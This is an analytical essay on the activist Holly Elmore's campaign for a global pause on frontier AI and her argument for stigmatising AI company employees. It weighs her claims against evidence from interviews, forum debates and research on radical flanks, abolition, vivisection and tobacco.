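# Holly Elmore's case for treating frontier AI development as a moral wrong

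## Who Holly Elmore is and what she proposes

Holly Elmore is an American campaigner who wants governments to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. She founded and runs PauseAI US, a nonprofit that lobbies for an international treaty to impose such a halt. She opposes frontier AI, which means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones, led by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. She holds that this work is morally wrong and that people who take part in it should lose social standing. Many people who share her fear of the work do not draw the same conclusions.

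### The danger and the pause

Developers train frontier models on huge amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour by hand, and nobody yet has a dependable way to make a system more capable than people do what people want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. In an early 2024 podcast, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore argued that humans owe their place among other species to their intelligence, and that a system that took away this advantage would endanger us even without wishing us harm, if nobody knew how to tell it what is good for us. Her case does not depend on extinction. She also counts human disempowerment and mass job loss as reasons to act, and thinks that making a very powerful entity nobody can control is bad enough on its own.

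In mid-2026, Elmore put her probability of disaster at 50 to 60 percent, higher than in the past. She was talking to Liron Shapira, himself a member of PauseAI US, on *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his debate show. Her argument depends very little on the number, and she said she doesn't really think that way. She finds it intolerable to be under the risk at all. Shapira objected that the gamble has worked out so far, since the AI of early 2026 is worth far more to its users than that of 2022. Elmore replied that you can survive fifty rounds of Russian roulette and it is still reckless to play the next one. To rebut her, a critic would therefore have to show that a private company may impose a 10 percent risk on everybody else, not just that the odds are 10 percent rather than 50.

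Elmore uses "pause" to mean an indefinite global halt to developing more capable AI, lasting until developers can do it safely. It would be indefinite because she wants evidence, rather than a set date, to determine when it ends. When a listener to the podcast asked whether some level of spending on safety research would make a pause unnecessary, she said no, because the problem may have no solution. She could imagine changing her mind if researchers learned to predict a model's behavior from its internals without running it. If fifty years went by without progress, she would call for a stop rather than a pause.

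"Global" means a treaty, preferably under the United Nations and modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore adds representative oversight as a second condition for resuming development. On this view, a company that solved alignment tomorrow would still have no right to go ahead without that oversight.

Some people who like the idea of a pause would rather have it later. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the phrase "surgical pause" for a halt timed to begin when models are advanced enough to teach researchers a lot but not yet dangerous. Elmore thinks this is hopeless as policy because nobody knows when models will become dangerous and campaigns take years to win anything. She also thinks an early halt leaves some safety margin if someone cheats and gets enough chips.

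She takes more seriously the technical worry that algorithms would keep improving during a halt, so the first big training run afterwards might produce a sudden jump in ability that nobody had prepared for. She answers that the market for chips would shrink once nobody could train at the frontier, that algorithms would then improve more slowly, and that any law should require monitoring of algorithms as well as hardware. The claim about the chip market looks doubtful, because data centres also run the models people already use, and that demand would remain under a ban on training.

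### From animal welfare to the Meta protest

Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard. She then studied the welfare of wild animals at the think tank Rethink Priorities, according to the notes to London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*. She came to both the job and her worries about AI through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and from which many AI safety workers came. For about ten years she heard the arguments about AI and left the problem to others. She once asked why nobody was talking to the public. She recalled to Shapira being told that the subject sounded weird and put people off, that the community would look weird too, and that it was better to fix the problem quietly.

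The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led Elmore to abandon that reasoning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and polls soon found that most American adults liked the idea. Elmore concluded that the Overton window, the range of positions a person can state in public without seeming extreme, had moved. She began working on AI that April and expected many others to join her.

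Her first protest took place outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September 2023, the date jacobjacob gives in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. The protesters objected that Meta released its language models for anyone to copy, which nobody can undo. Elmore said 25 people attended, correcting her interviewer at The Inside View, who remembered ten. Reporters were so interested that she could hardly keep up. A second protest, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world ahead of the British government's AI safety summit. It drew less attention, and Elmore guessed this was because a company makes a clearer opponent than a summit in another country.

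The next protest, in February 2024, was against OpenAI. By then Elmore was setting up PauseAI US as a legal entity separate from the global PauseAI group. The protest went well, but a dispute followed over its press release, which had wrongly stated that OpenAI changed its charter to allow military work. The company had changed only its usage policy. Although Elmore corrected the error before the event, one participant drafted a public complaint and proposed that the EA community find ways to restrain such actions. Elmore replied in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a running series of her short posts on the EA Forum, that PauseAI US is not an EA organisation and does not need EA's approval.

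### The missing mood

The crowd Elmore expected in 2023 never came. By her account, people who had talked for years about preventing everyone's death showed no enthusiasm for asking the public to help. She calls this a "missing mood", meaning that people lack the feeling that should accompany their belief if they really hold it. Her protests were partly meant to supply that feeling, since an onlooker might otherwise ask why no one is in the street if AI is so dangerous.

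Elmore saw the same thing again in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, the forum where much of this community gathers, and she had assumed its members would be thrilled. They seemed more interested in criticisms of the book. Elmore concluded that they had come for an interesting technical subject and cared more about that than the outcome.

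There are other explanations. The people who run LessWrong told Shapira that their site exists to surface new ideas and does not promote anything, including Yudkowsky's book. Some readers of Elmore's forum posts gave a strategic reason: society may get only one chance at a pause, and would waste it by pausing before AI starts to speed up its own development. One of them took this argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. Elmore thinks it is an excuse, since support for a pause should grow as people get used to the idea. But a person could believe the argument and still be as frightened as she is.

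A commenter quoted Elmore a survey of EA Forum users in which 26 percent wanted some form of pause now and another 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build AI of general human ability. This complicates things further, though answering a survey takes little effort and Elmore's complaint was about what people do. Another commenter, who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with her about the lack of courage, admitted to having struggled with it there, and said that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think themselves immune. The missing mood is decent evidence that these communities were not organising, but weaker evidence of why they were not than she makes it out to be.

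### Three claims

Out of this disappointment came a position with three parts, which Elmore tends to assert together and which readers tend to accept or reject together. They are separable:

1. Building dangerous AI is wrong. Companies that make ever more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe wrong the people they put at risk, even if the gamble comes off.
2. People should say so openly, and should say it of individuals as well as of policies.
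3. Saying so will help to bring about a pause.

The first is a moral claim, which Elmore makes on two grounds. She argues that frontier AI development is reckless, and that a few companies are deciding everyone's future without asking them, which she described to Shapira as "a coup of everyone on Earth". The second objection would still apply even if the systems were proven safe.

In her farewell to the EA Forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told readers to be ashamed of their complicity. She wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, though she would help anyone who wanted to leave. By June 2026 she was defending callouts, meaning public moral criticism of named people for their choices. The subtitle of one post on her blog equates hesitating to correct the builders of dangerous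 AI with selling out "the entire world for their comfort".

The third claim is a prediction about how people react, and someone can accept the first claim but reject the third. One reader of the farewell post had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of Elmore's earlier writing, and agreed that EAs who work on AI development should stop. That reader still thought it a bad idea to write off people like themselves. Another, responding to Elmore's charge of cowardice, agreed that many people in AI governance lack courage but expected shouting at them to produce little but strife. Yudkowsky wants a treaty as much as Elmore does, but by her account he was angry about the callouts and compared them to executing prisoners of war.

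One can also hold the second claim without the third, by treating candour as a duty whether or not it does any good. Elmore sometimes talks this way. She said that she makes her remarks about one policy writer who had joined OpenAI because they are what she thinks, and she admitted that her conduct online has not been "totally calculated for impact". At other times she defends the same remarks as her best chance of shaking people out of their excuses. The defence from candour requires only that the criticism be true and fair, but the tactical defence depends on the remarks having that effect, so it could fail even if every word were deserved.

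### Washington, and where stigma fits

Elmore wants frontier AI development to be both moralized and stigmatized. Moralization happens when people come to see something as right or wrong, rather than as a matter of taste or of costs and benefits. Stigma is a loss of social standing that comes from doing or belonging to something others disapprove of. Moralization can happen without stigma, since many people think factory farming is wrong but would still socialize with factory farmers.

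Judging by where her organisation puts its effort, though, stigma is a side project. It came up almost as an afterthought in the early 2024 interview, when she suggested that disapproval might put some recruits off joining OpenAI but added that she wasn't sure. She was already hoping for a bill in Congress that volunteers could ask their representatives to support. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington. She told Shapira that she had expected PauseAI US to spend its time protesting directly against the industry, but that it now concentrates on connecting constituents with their elected officials. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model that year encouraged her. She thought that an executive order was a strange way to impose them, but that it showed a government could stop a company if it wanted to.

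PauseAI US reported in the spring of 2026 that it had founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. That is a lot for what it describes as a small staff, but if every message had gone to Congress, each of the 535 members would have received about nine. In April volunteers came to Washington for *PauseCon US*, a conference that trained them in lobbying and sent them to the offices of their own representatives and senators. It was to end with the group's largest demonstration so far, on the Capitol lawn on 13 April. PauseAI's invitation to the demonstration cited nuclear arms reductions, the limits on chemical and biological weapons and the rescue of the ozone layer as proof that rivals can agree. Elmore has not given up protest altogether, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions a speech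 she gave at a march called Stop the AI Race.

Elmore says that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of EA causes, gave her nonsensical reasons for not looking into a pause. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, complains more broadly that grassroots groups get far less funding than the rest of the AI safety field. Gates founded such a group and so is not a neutral source.

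The demand has spread well beyond Elmore. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reported in September that Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in the 2026 election, supported a pause. A group of online video creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers is collecting signatures for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The statement doesn't name any company or condemn anyone, so people can campaign for something close to Elmore's policy without making her second claim.

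Elmore told Shapira that she cares about punishment only insofar as it helps prevent the disaster, and she presumably judges stigma the same way. In 2024 she noticed a problem with using stigma. Her volunteers were mostly ordinary people, many of them older or Republican, and she doubted that OpenAI's staff would feel much pressure from them. Any disapproval that might affect the staff would have to come from the AI safety community, which she has since left.

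## Why Elmore wants AI company work to carry stigma

Elmore's argument for stigma starts with hiring. AI companies compete for a small pool of very able people, and she thinks that admiration helps attract them and that some would work elsewhere without it. She also argues that losing worried employees would not make the companies more dangerous, and that being polite to the people who join is a mistake.

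### Admiration as part of the pay

In her early 2024 interview with The Inside View, Elmore said she knew people at OpenAI who would never have taken the job if it had carried social stigma. Instead, she said, they got a wonderful workplace, "a zillion dollars", interesting problems, and a world that thought they were heroes. Some of the admiration came from people who feared AI. According to an EA Forum essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, prominent safety advocates urged engineers to apply to Anthropic after its founding in 2021. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs there as the company turned to commercial and military customers.

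This is weak evidence about how recruits decide, because Elmore was giving her own judgement of her acquaintances and did not claim that they had told her so. People will also put up with a good deal of disapproval for pay like Anthropic's. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about his new job, one reader put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

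Elmore's interviewer raised another doubt, that protesters might just make OpenAI's staff angrier. The interviewer said that the whole world was watching the staff when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and they mostly seemed to conclude that the board was in the way. Elmore answered that employees who replied to her online had seemed hurt, which suggested that they wanted to be the good guys. She conceded that her disapproval would not outweigh a job people love and claimed only that it "might affect marginal cases".

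### An invented example: a hundred job offers

Suppose an AI company makes 100 job offers (the numbers are invented). Sixty candidates would accept regardless of what their friends thought, and thirty would refuse anyway. The other ten lean slightly towards accepting. Without stigma, the company hires 70 people. If disapproval changes the minds of four of the ten, the company hires 66.

About two candidates in three accept, so the company fills the four places by making six more offers. It loses only the difference in output between the four people it wanted and their replacements. If each replacement is 90 percent as productive, that is 0.4 of an employee, or just under 0.6 percent of what the 70 would have produced. If talent is so scarce that the replacements are only half as good, the loss is two employees, or about 3 percent. The company could also try to win the four back with higher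 pay. If that took $50,000 a year each, and all 70 had to get the same raise, it would cost $3.5 million a year, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, whose valuation Shapira put at over a trillion dollars.

The effect would be larger if refusals spread, and whether they spread depends partly on who disapproves. One commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* thought social conformity was the main reason so few people openly opposed working at AI companies. The commenter added that most people cannot easily judge whether an insider does any good, so they defer to others who approve of working there. If that is right, a few respected people who changed their minds could persuade many others in a way that protesters they don't know could not.

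But the effect of stigma also depends on which four candidates it puts off. Suppose 14 of the original 70 were seriously worried about the danger. Disapproval has the most force with people who already half agree with it, so suppose also that all four come from this group and that none of their replacements shares the worry. The company then has 10 worried employees instead of 14. It has lost less than 1 percent of its output, but 29 percent of the staff most likely to object to something reckless. This is the best objection to Elmore's plan, and it would still stand with better recruitment numbers.

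Elmore answered in 2024 that losing safety staff is not "that big of a loss". She did not think OpenAI's safety researchers were working on anything that would fundamentally make AI safe, and she said people who really cared about safety would not work with the companies at all. If she is right, the world loses little when four of a company's 14 worried employees leave. But stigma might do more harm than good if 14 such employees can sometimes stop a bad decision that 10 cannot.

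### Influence from within

Elmore accepts that it once seemed sensible for people worried about AI to join the companies, since a company building something dangerous ought to have a safety team. She thinks the companies then "captured the people who cared about it". Her main evidence in 2024 was the aftermath of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's safety staff joined their colleagues in posting that the company was nothing without its people, even though Altman had boasted that the board could fire him. Some of them told her they had signed the staff letter supporting him because, if everyone moved to Microsoft, they would want a safety team there too. She "sort of understood", but she no longer saw them as heroes.

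By 2026 her example was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Hubinger helped write the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about what it would do if its models reached certain levels of danger, and had argued to Elmore that conditional promises like these were better than a pause. She told Shapira that Anthropic had since dropped two sets of commitments and that Hubinger still worked there.

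An Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion gave Elmore's theory some support. The employee thought that owning company shares had almost no effect on their judgement, but that their social environment, a stable high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and having inside knowledge did affect it. These influences are close to what Elmore means by capture. However, the employee was aware of them and acknowledged them publicly.

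The theory faced a harder test in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, had counted a few dozen fewer names on 28 July, so people kept signing after the statement became news. Some coverage, such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the statement sound closer to Elmore's position than it was. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

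Signing also took limited courage, because some of the bosses had signed. But a global pause would need such tools, and over a thousand insiders had asked for them.

The second episode is more awkward for Elmore. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that several of Coxon's colleagues backed the warning while still working at Anthropic. One was Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A little over two months earlier, Elmore had cited Hubinger as an example of someone the company had absorbed.

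So the companies do not reliably rid employees of their fears or stop them from voicing them. The evidence still fits a weaker version of Elmore's claim, that employees say alarming things and then go back to work, since neither the letter nor the posts committed anyone to stop building. Yet she also told Shapira that some of Anthropic's moves, such as talk of having the option to pause, looked like attempts to appease its staff. She sees this as a way to relieve internal pressure. But if a company has to appease its staff, they have some influence over it, and that influence would weaken if the most worried employees left.

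### The Carlsmith case

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about whether AI systems might seek power over people. On 3 November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the constitution for its model Claude, a document describing the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith said that working at Anthropic might be the best way he could help, though he was not confident of it. The job suited his training. A badly written constitution could also be dangerous, since a model might cause a disaster by doing exactly what it was told. After years of writing about frontier AI from a distance, he also wanted to see it up close.

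He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, because a leading company can study frightening behaviour in its own models, publish what it finds and support regulation. He felt worse when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, though he admitted in a footnote that a proper comparison would require imagining what all its staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would severely damage the company.

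He told people who feared the job would change him that Anthropic had agreed to let him write freely about AI, with approval needed only for writing about his own work there. He said he would see a breakdown of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave, and that he would keep talking to people outside the company. He would not rule out coming to agree with his colleagues, since they might be right.

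The same essay contains much of Elmore's case against the industry. Carlsmith gave the technology a double-digit chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species" and thought Anthropic itself might cause this. He said no company had an adequate plan and no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

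Elmore's public response to Carlsmith was "Sellout", and she called his essay "grade A cope". She told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to join and then seemed to treat having listed them as permission. She could not stand to see people congratulating him. She calls this kind of reasoning "the Anthropic defense", in which people say they had to do something because of what would have happened otherwise. She objects that whoever uses the defense also gets to make up what would have happened otherwise.

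Elmore has found a real weakness in Carlsmith's argument, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check his claim that it would be worse. He also wrote that the company might one day have to drop out of the race, but he did not say when, and readers on both forums asked him. But Elmore needs this kind of reasoning too, since her claim that losing safety staff is no great loss is also a guess about a world nobody has seen.

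Other readers had made her point at greater length. One wrote on the EA Forum that the essay read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith must know "deep down" that the job was unconscionable. By that reader's own count, 16 people had marked the comment as wrong and three as right. Someone replied that Carlsmith probably weighed the arguments differently. Elmore's one-word criticism caused much more trouble. She said it struck a nerve and magazines wrote about it, which surprised her because she thought it was mild. She thinks the reason is that Carlsmith was so well liked that his arrival had reassured Anthropic's other employees about their own choice. If so, calling him out would matter more than dissuading one recruit in a hundred.

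Elmore hopes a callout will make people reflect. She described it to Shapira as "hitting people in a sensitive place and making them look inside". She thinks good people will care more about the consequences of their work than about the insult. If she asked them gently whether they had considered the risks, they would say they had been considering them for ten years.

Carlsmith's case supports the last part. A LessWrong reader politely asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares in a company whose safety he would be helping to judge. Carlsmith called this a good nudge, weighed the conflict of interest against donations, family and freedom in a long, candid reply, and decided to take the shares for now. There is no sign that the word "Sellout" had any more effect on him, and Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* lists him as working on Claude's constitution. The word did affect the writer who interviewed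 Elmore for *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and began to wonder if that was too forgiving.

### Friends of the industry

Elmore also objects to friendships between the people who warn that AI might kill everyone and the people who build it. A member of the public who learns that the two groups go to parties together will reasonably ask whether those giving the warning mean it. Elmore told The Inside View that it was as if climate campaigners dated oil executives.

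However, a warning may be more believable when it comes from someone whose financial interests go against it. A LessWrong reader made this point about Carlsmith's shares, but thought it mattered mainly inside a company, because so many outsiders assume that talk of extinction is good for business. Coxon's post had over 100 million views, compared with about 6 million for a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024, so the public will listen to an insider, at least one who has just quit. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since by September most Americans had turned against new data centres.

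Elmore makes the same complaint about people who only write about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter reviews new models in detail, puts the chance of disaster at around 70 percent but plainly enjoys using Claude. Elmore compared him to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank and has made all his friends there. Shapira defended him as a careful analyst who keeps telling his readers how dangerous the models are, and recalled Mowshowitz saying that he seemed to get a lot of criticism for his role.

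Shapira then asked why she had spared him. He uses Claude, praises it on his show and owns shares in Google. Elmore said his investments were "playing with fire", but that he did not hype new releases and she might be going easy on a friend. She sometimes uses language models herself. The argument from recruitment applies to people who build frontier AI, and barely applies to people who buy or like it. If all of them might be stigmatized, a job candidate has less reason to think that turning down the offer will make a difference.

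### Guessing at motives

Elmore calls it "toxic charity" when giving people the benefit of the doubt becomes a rule that you may not say what you reasonably infer about them unless they would describe themselves that way. Companies and their staff can use this rule to avoid criticism. They are already getting what they want, so they can carry on as long as everyone politely suspends judgement.

Shapira thinks it is useful for Elmore to tell someone that the job they have just accepted is wrong, but he objects when she goes on to announce why they accepted it. Shapira and Elmore argued over the example of the policy writer Dean Ball, whose confident manner she had publicly described as an act covering a need for approval. Shapira said that Ball might simply be cocky, that two people can behave alike for different reasons, and that people often do not know their own motives. Anyone who makes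 ten such guesses will get one or two right and some wrong.

Elmore replied that motives are not private when they drive what someone does to everybody else, and that listeners can watch Ball and decide for themselves. She said nobody could know whether she was wrong.

This is the weakest part of her case. She treats her targets' reactions as confirmation that she is right. She took Ball's anger as a sign that he was fragile, and said Mowshowitz was upset "probably because there's some truth to it". By that standard, objecting to a false accusation would confirm it. Her account of whether these people know what they are doing also shifts. In the subtitle of a June 2026 post, she wrote that everyone she has called out "already made a conscious deal with the devil", but she told Shapira that she was trying to reach people who let themselves be deluded.

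Elmore's criticism of Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the work on Claude's constitution, includes a good argument that does not depend on psychology. She asks why one company should write the values of a system that may end up looking after humanity. Shapira answered that Askell leads a team and can take in other people's views. He preferred to criticize the idea that giving today's models a pleasant personality solves the alignment problem. Elmore had also called Askell a bad person, a charge that took up ten minutes of her February 2026 conversation with Wright, *Is Anthropic Misanthropic?* (Wright, 2026). In March she wrote that every flattering profile of Askell was meant to protect Claude's use in war. When Shapira asked about this, she cited the timing and said she thought the company capable of it.

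The row over her February 2024 protest at OpenAI shows the same impatience applied to a claim that people can check. Weeks before the protest, she told The Inside View several times that OpenAI had changed its charter to permit military work. Her interviewer was uneasy about accusing the company when nobody knew what it was doing for the Pentagon. Elmore asked if they should wait until they knew for sure, "Cause they strategically prevent us from knowing those things." She was wrong about the charter, and her press release repeated the mistake. She later explained that she had slipped into using "charter" for both the charter and the usage policy.

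Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, drafted the complaint about it. By Elmore's account, he thought correcting the documents and telling the protesters' group chat was not enough, and that she should have changed the theme more radically or cancelled. She answered that she had planned the protest before the military story broke and that the policy change was still worth opposing. That seems a fair defence. But she could find and fix her mistake only because OpenAI's documents are public, and no document will show whether she is mistaken about what Ball or Askell secretly wants.

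### Holly's basilisk

Elmore has also suggested that building superintelligence might one day count as a crime. She calls the idea "Holly's basilisk", after Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help build it. In her version, humanity sees the danger in time, pauses, and then turns on the people who had been building it. Her model is the Nuremberg trials, where Nazi leaders were tried for crimes against humanity. She told Shapira that these crimes were not yet a legal category when the defendants committed them. AI developers might therefore be wrong to take comfort in breaking no law.

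Elmore said she would want an international court, not vigilantes, and was not advocating executions. She thinks prison would be just for people who knowingly impose a risk they openly admit to, though it might be wiser to offer them leniency in return for help with making things safe. She was not proposing a law. She wrote the piece for the people who would be on trial, who she thinks imagine only two futures, one in which they stay and perhaps become fantastically rich and one in which they leave and miss out. She wants them to consider a third, in which the world survives and regards them as villains. That prospect could tip the decision of a candidate who is nearly indifferent about a job offer, as a friend's disapproval could.

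Shapira thought the idea half-baked and argued for convincing lawmakers, banning the work and then punishing anyone who continued. The defendants at Nuremberg had taken part in killing millions, whereas a trial after a successful pause would concern a disaster that never happened. Elmore replies that people can already go to jail for breaking health codes, which address much smaller risks. That is true, but those people broke a rule that was already in force.

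The threat could also work against the pause, because an engineer who expects a pause to lead to prosecution has a new reason to hope it never comes. Offering leniency to those who cooperate would help if engineers believed the offer.

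## What other social movements show about stigma

Elmore often compares her campaign to older ones, including animal advocacy, climate activism and the abolition of slavery. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued for stigma at greater length and offers more examples. Their comparisons support different claims, and some are much sounder than others.

### The PETA claim

Elmore told The Inside View in a 2024 interview that when people learned she was vegetarian, some said that was fine as long as she wasn't with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a group known for outrageous stunts. They thought PETA had put them off the cause, but Elmore thinks it had changed their view of "what was acceptable to do to animals" without their noticing.

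If she is right, a campaign can influence people who say they can't stand it. But her acquaintances might have accepted vegetarians anyway, and according to Quillette's *What PETA Has Cost the Animal Rights Movement* (2018), many animal advocates constantly complain that people dismiss their cause because of PETA.

Researchers have tested a related idea, the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members change support for its moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first experiment, about 1,100 participants read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's goal and tactics. It wanted either kinder farming or an end to all use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or used radical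 tactics, which included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks in blood and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. The second group always held peaceful demonstrations outside factory farms, and its description never changed.

The bloody tactics lowered participants' opinion of the group that used them but slightly increased support for the peaceful group, with an average score of 5.25 against 5.01. The difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the second experiment, on climate groups, found an effect of about the same size.

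This only partly supports Elmore. The researchers measured support for groups, and her claim is about how people think we may treat animals. The benefit also came from radical tactics. An extreme demand made peacefully by the first group did not significantly change support for the other group. PauseAI US makes a big demand and rules out disruptive stunts, so this experiment gives little reason to expect it to make other groups look moderate. A callout might count as a radical tactic, but neither of the invented groups in the first experiment publicly shamed individuals.

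*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* also provides some evidence from real protests, using a survey of 1,415 people around the time that Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies rose too, which is closer to the change Elmore describes, but the researchers attributed this mostly to news coverage of a United Nations climate summit.

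Elmore also needs the change to last. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026), Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the month after heavier coverage of a radical climate group, commenters at left-leaning outlets became warmer towards a moderate group, while those at right-leaning outlets became cooler. The researchers found no such benefit over longer periods.

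### Oil executives, abolitionists and doctors

Elmore's comparison with climate campaigners and oil executives is about credibility. It doesn't show that shunning an industry slows it down, and the world burns more oil now than when the modern climate movement began.

The comparison with slavery is more of an accusation. In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* (2025), Elmore imagines an EA Forum argument set in 1858. A user whose uncle owns slaves complains that an abolitionist is too extreme, and asks how the movement could offer the plantation job the user trained for. The abolitionist suggests telling the uncle that he is wrong and staying out of his business. Readers voted Elmore's post down to minus 23.

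Elmore made her remark about radical abolitionists in reply to Ben West, a forum user who had brought up the New York Manumission Society. The society promoted gradual emancipation, although more than half of its members owned slaves. Elmore said this was more like voluntary safety commitments, and that neither slavery nor AI should be left to "the whims of the guilty parties". She added that it was fine for West to admit to not being a radical abolitionist, "but most modern people think they would have".

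The history supports West more than Elmore allowed. John Jay, a leading member of the society who owned slaves, signed New York's gradual abolition law as governor in 1799. But slavery in the state did not end until 1827, 28 years later, and Elmore does not think we have that long.

Two other readers disputed the comparison itself. Jesse Gainsburg, who accepts comparing factory farming to slavery, objected that slavery caused real suffering, whereas artificial general intelligence may never arrive. Eric Neyman said that an abolitionist is just someone who opposes slavery, and that most EAs would have been abolitionists, since most oppose factory farming now. In another comment, Elmore asked whether tolerating slavery would have been fine as long as people "thought it was wrong in theory".

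Elmore's June 2026 post *Overton window shift amnesia* explains why people forget that their views have changed. She thinks they remember being kinder or more progressive than average, then interpret that memory by today's standards. She remembers almost no one older than her supporting gay marriage in 2000, though many of the same people now believe they always supported it. She expects a pause in AI development to seem impossible until people start to see it as inevitable.

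That is a good reason not to treat current opinion as fixed. But we also forget the campaigns that failed, whose members may have been just as sure that history would vindicate them. A campaign can also win and still be wrong. In 2023 Elmore included the temperance movement in a list of advocacy that worked. The movement won a national ban on alcohol in 1920, but the United States repealed it in 1933.

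Elmore has also compared computer scientists to doctors, suggesting that they could take an oath without the industry's permission. They could, and many AI researchers have already signed pledges not to build autonomous weapons. But a company can hire someone who hasn't sworn the oath. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes to address this by making AI engineering a profession whose members, rather than their employers, control how systems are designed. Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* describes the plan as a licensing process like those for doctors and lawyers. If the law required a licence, a company could not hire an unlicensed engineer to replace one who refused. This version would need approval from legislators, though not from the industry.

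### Miller's moral backlash

Miller made his fullest case in 2023, in an essay for a contest on how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043. He argued that forecasters had overlooked the chance that the public would come to see AI research as evil. He was making a prediction and took no position on whether this would be good. He expected public anger to begin with visible harms, such as lost jobs, AI made for sex, and criminals hijacking AI systems to kill people.

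He then described how the anger would slow research. AI researchers would lose friends and spouses, and landlords would refuse to rent to them. They would be easy to drive out because they were used to admiration and could find well-paid work in video games or cybersecurity. Investors would avoid AI companies and the larger firms associated with them, like Microsoft and Google. Suppliers of chips, legal advice and office space would pull out too. Governments would then find it fairly easy to pass laws, as Miller thinks they did against chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

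Investors have so far done the opposite, as Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation shows. Miller's evidence that stigma can hold back a research field came from behaviour genetics, intelligence research and his own field, evolutionary psychology. He said critics on the left had deterred students and cut off government funding. These fields might well have grown faster without the criticism, but a controversial subject can still do very well. In 2022, geneticists published a study of educational attainment using data from 3 million people.

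Miller later argued openly for stigma, and said it had been central to almost every successful movement for moral progress. His list, which is much longer than Elmore's, includes the campaigns against slavery, vivisection, landmines, and chemical and biological weapons. He also argued that enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require police and soldiers, who would not use force against developers unless they already thought the ban was righteous. That last claim seems too strong, since police enforce many laws that nobody feels righteous about.

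Vivisection is an awkward example for him. It resembles AI more than most of the other examples do, because campaigners condemned scientists for research that promised large benefits. But Britain began to license animal experiments in 1876, and its scientists still carry out more than 2.5 million procedures a year.

### Tobacco

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11 percent did in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress required warnings on packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971. People still smoked in offices and on planes then, so much of the stigma came after the first laws. Taxes, smoking bans and better information spread over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due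 to disapproval.

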